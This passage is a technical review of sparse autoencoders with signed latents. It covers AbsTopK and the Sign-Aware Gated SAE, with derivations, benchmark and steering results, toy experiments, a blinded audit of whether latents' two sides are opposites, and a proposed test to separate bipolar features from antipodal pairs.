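One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with a positive cosine for some and a negative one for others. Bal suggests that the SAE has too few separate directions but leaves the cause open. The wording of the sentences may contribute, because more concepts matched the same latents when Bal added sentences built from a shared template. The latent could also be one of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues describe. This would be easy to check by measuring how often it is active on ordinary text.

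## Sparse autoencoders that keep the sign

Two recent designs allow a latent to be negative, so one latent can cover both directions of an axis. AbsTopK (Zhu et al., October 2025) changes how the autoencoder chooses its active latents. The Sign-Aware Gated SAE (Wieciech et al., May 2026) gives every latent a threshold on each side of zero. Classical sparse coding, from which SAEs descend, already used coefficients of both signs.

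### Deriving AbsTopK

Zhu and colleagues start from the problem that an SAE solves approximately. For an activation vector x, the aim is to find latent values z that minimise

½‖x − (Dz + b)‖² + λR(z),

where the columns of D are the decoder directions, b is the decoder's constant and R is a penalty that favours sparse lists of values. A standard method, proximal gradient descent, alternates two steps. The first moves z in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error, which gives a new list u. The second replaces u with the list that best balances closeness to u against the penalty.

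If we start from z = 0 and use a step size of 1, the first step gives u = Dᵀ(x − b). Replacing the fixed weights in this formula with trainable ones gives the encoder of an SAE. The second step is the SAE's activation function, which depends on the penalty.

| Penalty | Negative values | Activation function |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the values | Forbidden | ReLU, after subtracting λ |
| Number of nonzero values | Forbidden | JumpReLU with threshold √(2λ) |
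| No more than k nonzero values | Forbidden | TopK |
| No more than k nonzero values | Allowed | AbsTopK |

The JumpReLU threshold comes from comparing how much keeping a value u and setting it to zero each add to the loss. Keeping it adds λ and setting it to zero adds u²/2, so keeping it gives a lower loss when u is above √(2λ).

AbsTopK keeps the k values furthest from zero, with their signs. In the earlier example, the encoder computed 2.0, 0.7, −0.3, 1.1 and −3.0. With k = 2, TopK kept 2.0 and 1.1, whereas AbsTopK would keep 2.0 and −3.0. The squares of the discarded values sum to 9.58 for TopK and 1.79 for AbsTopK.

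This comparison overstates the advantage of AbsTopK, because a trained TopK autoencoder could have another latent that points the opposite way and has the value 3.0. AbsTopK is equivalent to a TopK autoencoder with twice as many latents, in which each latent has a partner with exactly opposite weights. Its encoder computes ten values here, the original five and their negatives, and the two largest are 3.0 and 2.0. A TopK autoencoder of double width can represent anything that AbsTopK can, but it has twice as many weights to train.

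### How AbsTopK performed

Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on two middle layers from each of Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Each autoencoder had 16 times as many latents as its layer had dimensions. For AbsTopK and TopK, k was about a tenth of the number of dimensions, from 51 in Pythia to 256 in Qwen. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error in most settings.

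They also used six tasks from SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders. The table shows the average score over the eight combinations of model and layer (higher is better) and the number of combinations in which AbsTopK alone scored best.

| Task | AbsTopK | TopK | JumpReLU | AbsTopK best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a misleading cue from a classifier | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 8 of 8 |
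| Disrupting one class without affecting others | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 8 of 8 |
| Changing one fact about an entity and no others | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 6 of 8 |
| Classifying text from a few latents | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 6 of 8 |
| Removing knowledge of a subject | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 6 of 8 |
| Avoiding feature absorption | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 6 of 8 |

The advantage is consistent but mostly small, and the scores come without margins of error. The advantage is largest on the first two tasks, which Wieciech and colleagues left out of their own work because a 2026 audit had questioned the tasks' reliability. The design of the first task may also favour signed latents. The task is to remove a classifier's reliance on gender by deleting latents, and deleting one signed latent can remove both directions of a gender axis, which would take two deletions in a non-negative SAE.

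*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that TopK autoencoders with a frozen encoder or decoder remained competitive with fully trained ones on standard measures for Gemma 2 2B. A lead of two or three hundredths is therefore weak evidence that signed latents match the model's own features better.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether steering could make Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 2B safer without reducing their general ability. They measured safety with HarmBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests, and ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They compared the SAEs with difference-in-means, which takes the difference between a model's average activations on two labelled sets of examples. The table averages the results over two layers of each model.

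| Steering method | HarmBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 64.8 |
| JumpReLU latent | 74.2 | 61.9 |
| TopK latent | 73.8 | 62.0 |
| AbsTopK latent | 75.6 | 63.7 |
| Difference-in-means | 75.9 | 63.5 |

AbsTopK performs about as well as the method that needs labels, and it lowers general ability by about 1.1 points, compared with 2.8 for the other SAEs. This is useful in practice, but the test scores pushes in only one direction, so it doesn't show that the opposite sign of the same latent represents anything.

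### Two thresholds for one latent

The Sign-Aware Gated SAE builds on the gated SAE, which decides whether a latent is active separately from how large its value should be. For each latent, the encoder computes t, the position of the input along the latent's decoder direction after subtracting the decoder's constant. The gate value is π = αt + β, with trainable α and β, and the latent's activation is

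- ReLU(g₊t + m) if π is above δ₊,
- −ReLU(−g₋t + m) if π is below −δ₋,
- 0 otherwise.

Here δ₊ and δ₋ are the two thresholds, g₊ and g₋ set the scale of each sign, and m is a shared offset. Suppose both thresholds are 0.5, α and the scales are 1, and β and m are 0. Then t = 0.4 gives 0, t = 0.8 gives 0.8, and t = −0.8 gives −0.8. Subtracting the threshold from active values, as an L1 penalty does, would shrink the last two to 0.3 and −0.3.

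The sparsity penalty acts only on how far the gate value exceeds a threshold. A second reconstruction, made from the gate values alone, trains the gate. Without this second reconstruction, the SAE used only about two latents per token, and 98% of its latents were never active.

The separate thresholds are unnecessary. Thresholds of 0.6 above zero and 0.2 below it are equivalent to a single threshold of 0.4 on both sides with β lowered by 0.2. Separate scales didn't help on real activations either, so Wieciech and colleagues now recommend one threshold and one scale for both signs.

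### Toy tests with known pairs

In the first toy test, Wieciech and colleagues generated 128 signed quantities along random directions in 512 dimensions. An SAE with 128 signed latents had almost the same reconstruction error as a gated SAE with 256 non-negative latents (0.00996 for both). With only 128 non-negative latents, the error was 0.01298, and the SAE failed to capture most of the negative values.

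The test with mutually exclusive opposite features used k antipodal pairs in a plane and compared k signed latents with 2k non-negative ones. With eight pairs, the signed SAE learned one direction for each pair instead of one for each feature. The values of one example signed latent formed a large group at zero and smaller groups on either side.

With 16 pairs, this arrangement failed as soon as two pairs were active at once. Fewer than 5% of the pairs then had a single latent that followed both members with the correct signs. Some information about the sign remained, with a correlation of about 0.55 between a pair's true value and its best latent. An SAE with 2k signed latents deteriorated faster, probably because it could represent each pair with either one latent or two.

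Part of the difficulty is that the test uses a plane. With only two coordinates and 120 ways to choose two active pairs from 16, different combinations can produce the same point. The result might be better in a layer with thousands of dimensions. But language models have many features active at once, and Wieciech and colleagues claim one latent per pair only for inputs with a single active pair.

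### Language models

Wieciech and colleagues trained SAEs on the feed-forward output, attention output and residual stream of a middle layer in Pythia-1B and in SmolLM3-3B. With about 64 active latents per token, 16,384 signed latents reconstructed the activations about as well as 32,768 non-negative ones in a gated SAE. The difference in R² ranged from −0.008 to +0.022.

Many of the non-negative latents were dead (never active), so the comparison doesn't show that signed latents halve the width an SAE needs. At Pythia's feed-forward output, 74% of the non-negative latents were dead, which left only about 8,600 in use, while nearly all of the 16,384 signed latents were active. The signed SAE therefore had almost twice as many working latents, despite its smaller nominal width. At equal nominal width, the signed SAE was better at the feed-forward outputs, slightly worse at the attention outputs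 and about equal in the residual stream.

The next table gives the share of latents that used both signs in SAEs with 16,384 latents. A latent counted only if it had at least 32 active tokens for each sign and enough activity to estimate its scale.

| Model and site | Sign-Aware Gated SAE | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, feed-forward | 28% | 100% |
| Pythia-1B, attention | 14% | 90% |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | 48% | 100% |
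| SmolLM3-3B, feed-forward | 77% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention | 32% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | 8% | 100% |

Both methods used the same activations, so the gap between the columns comes from the autoencoders. A high share doesn't measure how many opposite pairs the language model itself contains. The ranking of the sites also depends on the measure. In SAEs of twice this width, 12 of the 64 latents with the largest activations at Pythia's attention output were strongly two-sided, the most at any site, while each feed-forward output had at most one.

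### One signed latent or two non-negative ones

The main argument for signed latents is that they represent a bipolar feature with a single latent. When an SAE splits sentiment into a praise latent and a complaint latent, a researcher who finds one may miss the other, or fail to notice that the two form a scale.

But if the axis holds two unrelated features, such as French and dogs, at opposite signs, a signed latent puts both under one label. Different inputs cause its positive and negative values, and later layers may use them for different purposes. Deleting the latent would damage how the model handles both subjects, and its average activation could be close to zero even if both were common.

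Splitting a signed latent into its positive and negative parts loses no information, but merging two non-negative latents does unless their decoder directions are exact opposites and they are never active together. It therefore seems safer to describe the two signs of a latent separately, as Choi and colleagues did for neurons, until there is evidence that they belong to one quantity.

A signed dictionary saves one latent for each pair of opposite features. If 10% of 1,000 features are paired, it needs 950 latents instead of 1,000. The extra thresholds and scale add only three numbers to a latent whose decoder direction already has 2,048, so Wieciech and colleagues calculate that the design saves parameters once about 0.29% of features are paired. The signed dictionary doesn't reduce the number of active latents.

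A signed SAE can also use one latent for two features that the model doesn't store as opposites. Suppose two equally important features never occur together, and the cosine c between their directions is zero or negative. Wieciech and colleagues show that a single latent direction must miss at least a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their combined squared length. This minimum is zero for exact opposites, a quarter for features with a cosine of −0.5, and half for features at right angles. An SAE with too few latents may combine features despite this loss, so a latent with two unrelated sides need not reflect an antipodal pair in the model.

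### What steering in both directions establishes

Wieciech and colleagues tested 146 signed latents by setting each to strongly positive and negative values and recording how each setting changed the next-token probabilities. Their score is 1 if the two changes are exact opposites and −1 if they are the same. The signed latents averaged 0.83. Random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because pushing either way disrupted the predictions similarly. Pairs of nearly opposite latents from a gated SAE scored between −0.38 and −0.71. They conclude that a single signed latent can shift predictions in opposite directions, while a pair of non-negative latents does not.

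The comparison with random directions is convincing, but the comparison with pairs is less so. If two decoder directions were exact opposites, raising the second latent would be the same edit as pushing the first below zero, so the scores should be equally high. The low scores suggest that the chosen pairs were not close enough to opposite, or that the two edits differed greatly in strength.

A better control would take one non-negative latent and push the model both ways along its decoder direction. Researchers already set such latents to negative values to suppress a concept, as Zhu and colleagues did when they tested removing knowledge. If this control also scored about 0.8, two-way steering would not be an advantage of signed autoencoders.

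### Whether the two sides are opposites

Wieciech and colleagues also ran a blinded audit of 150 signed latents, 25 from each site. For each latent, two language-model judges received 12 passages from each side without labels or activation values, described both sides and classified the relationship between them.

The judges agreed on a classification for 135 latents and found a clear opposition in only two (1.5%). They judged the two sides unrelated in 64% of cases, close to the rates for randomly matched sides (65%), AbsTopK latents (59%) and nearly opposite pairs of non-negative latents (63%). One of the two clear oppositions responded to plural nouns for concrete, countable things on one side and for abstract things on the other.

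The audit probably misses some real relationships. When both groups of passages came from the same side of a latent, the judges recognised a relationship only 75% of the time. Both judges could make at least partial sense of both sides in only 36% of the latents, so many verdicts of "unrelated" may concern sides with no clear theme. Still, an error of that size could not turn 1.5% into a majority. The training objective rewards good reconstruction from few latents, whether or not the two sides of a latent are opposite in meaning.

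The published examples look more orderly, but Wieciech and colleagues selected them without blinding. Amazon Kiro, an AI assistant, wrote the descriptions from each latent's strongest activations. One latent at Pythia's attention output activates positively on passages about education-reform groups and negatively on text about media owned by Rupert Murdoch. The two subjects could easily appear in the same article about corporate influence on schools, but they have no obvious midpoint.

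Another latent, at SmolLM3's feed-forward output, supposedly responds positively to the ends of expository sentences and negatively to continuations in the middle of dialogue. The positive description is doubtful because the passage printed for it breaks off after "a Hungarian company, and", which is not the end of a sentence. The two descriptions also differ in both the kind of text and the position within the sentence. The latent could be a scale for either difference, or it could join two separate features. Under each of these readings, it would respond differently to the cases that the examples leave out.

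| Text | Scale of completeness | Scale from exposition to dialogue | Two separate features |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of an expository sentence | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Middle of an expository sentence | Negative | Positive | Near zero |
| End of a sentence in dialogue | Positive | Negative | Near zero |
| Middle of a turn in dialogue | Negative | Negative | Negative |

The man–woman latent from AbsTopK is a better candidate for a bipolar feature. If it is one, it should also separate pairs such as "king" and "queen" and stay near zero on "person".

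### Replications and other signed codes

AbsTopK appeared at ICLR in April 2026. The closest to an independent check is by Wieciech and colleagues, who trained it to compare it with their own method. At Pythia's feed-forward output, with 64 active latents, AbsTopK had an R² of 0.67, compared with 0.71 for the non-negative gated SAE and 0.74 for the signed one. Allowing negative values therefore does not guarantee better reconstruction. The comparison used different models from the original experiment and did not include an ordinary TopK autoencoder, so it is not a replication.

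No one seems to have independently replicated the Sign-Aware Gated SAE yet. The version with 32,768 latents failed badly on SmolLM3's residual stream, where R² fell as low as −4.3. The failures began when the thresholds started to train. They did not occur in runs that also reset the thresholds of dead latents whenever those latents were restarted.

Other work on signed dictionaries is still at an early stage. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) studies non-negative latents but outlines an extension to signed ones, which it leaves for later work. For two latents with values zᵢ and zⱼ, it defines

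κ = E[zᵢzⱼ] / E[|zᵢzⱼ|],

where both averages cover only inputs on which the two latents are active together. Non-negative latents always have κ = 1. If two signed latents have the same sign on half of these inputs and opposite signs on the other half, with equal sizes, κ is 0. Their interference then averages to zero even though it affects every one of those inputs, so an average could hide it.

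### An experiment to separate the two readings

Reconstruction scores can't distinguish a bipolar feature from an antipodal pair, because both can produce the same values along the same axis. A direct test would start with a trained signed SAE and replace each latent with two non-negative latents that have opposite encoder and decoder directions, which leaves the SAE's outputs unchanged. One would then continue training, letting the two latents in each pair change independently, and compare the result with a non-negative SAE of the same width trained from scratch.

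If the signed latent had joined features that the model stores in different directions, the halves should stop pointing in opposite directions and the reconstruction should improve. If they stay opposite, the axis probably exists in the model, but it could still hold either one quantity or two features. To tell which, one would choose texts that vary the two themes independently, as in the table for the SmolLM3 latent, and then check, as for a neuron, whether later units use the whole range or only one side. Running the same test on synthetic activations with a known mixture of both cases would show how often it gives the wrong answer.
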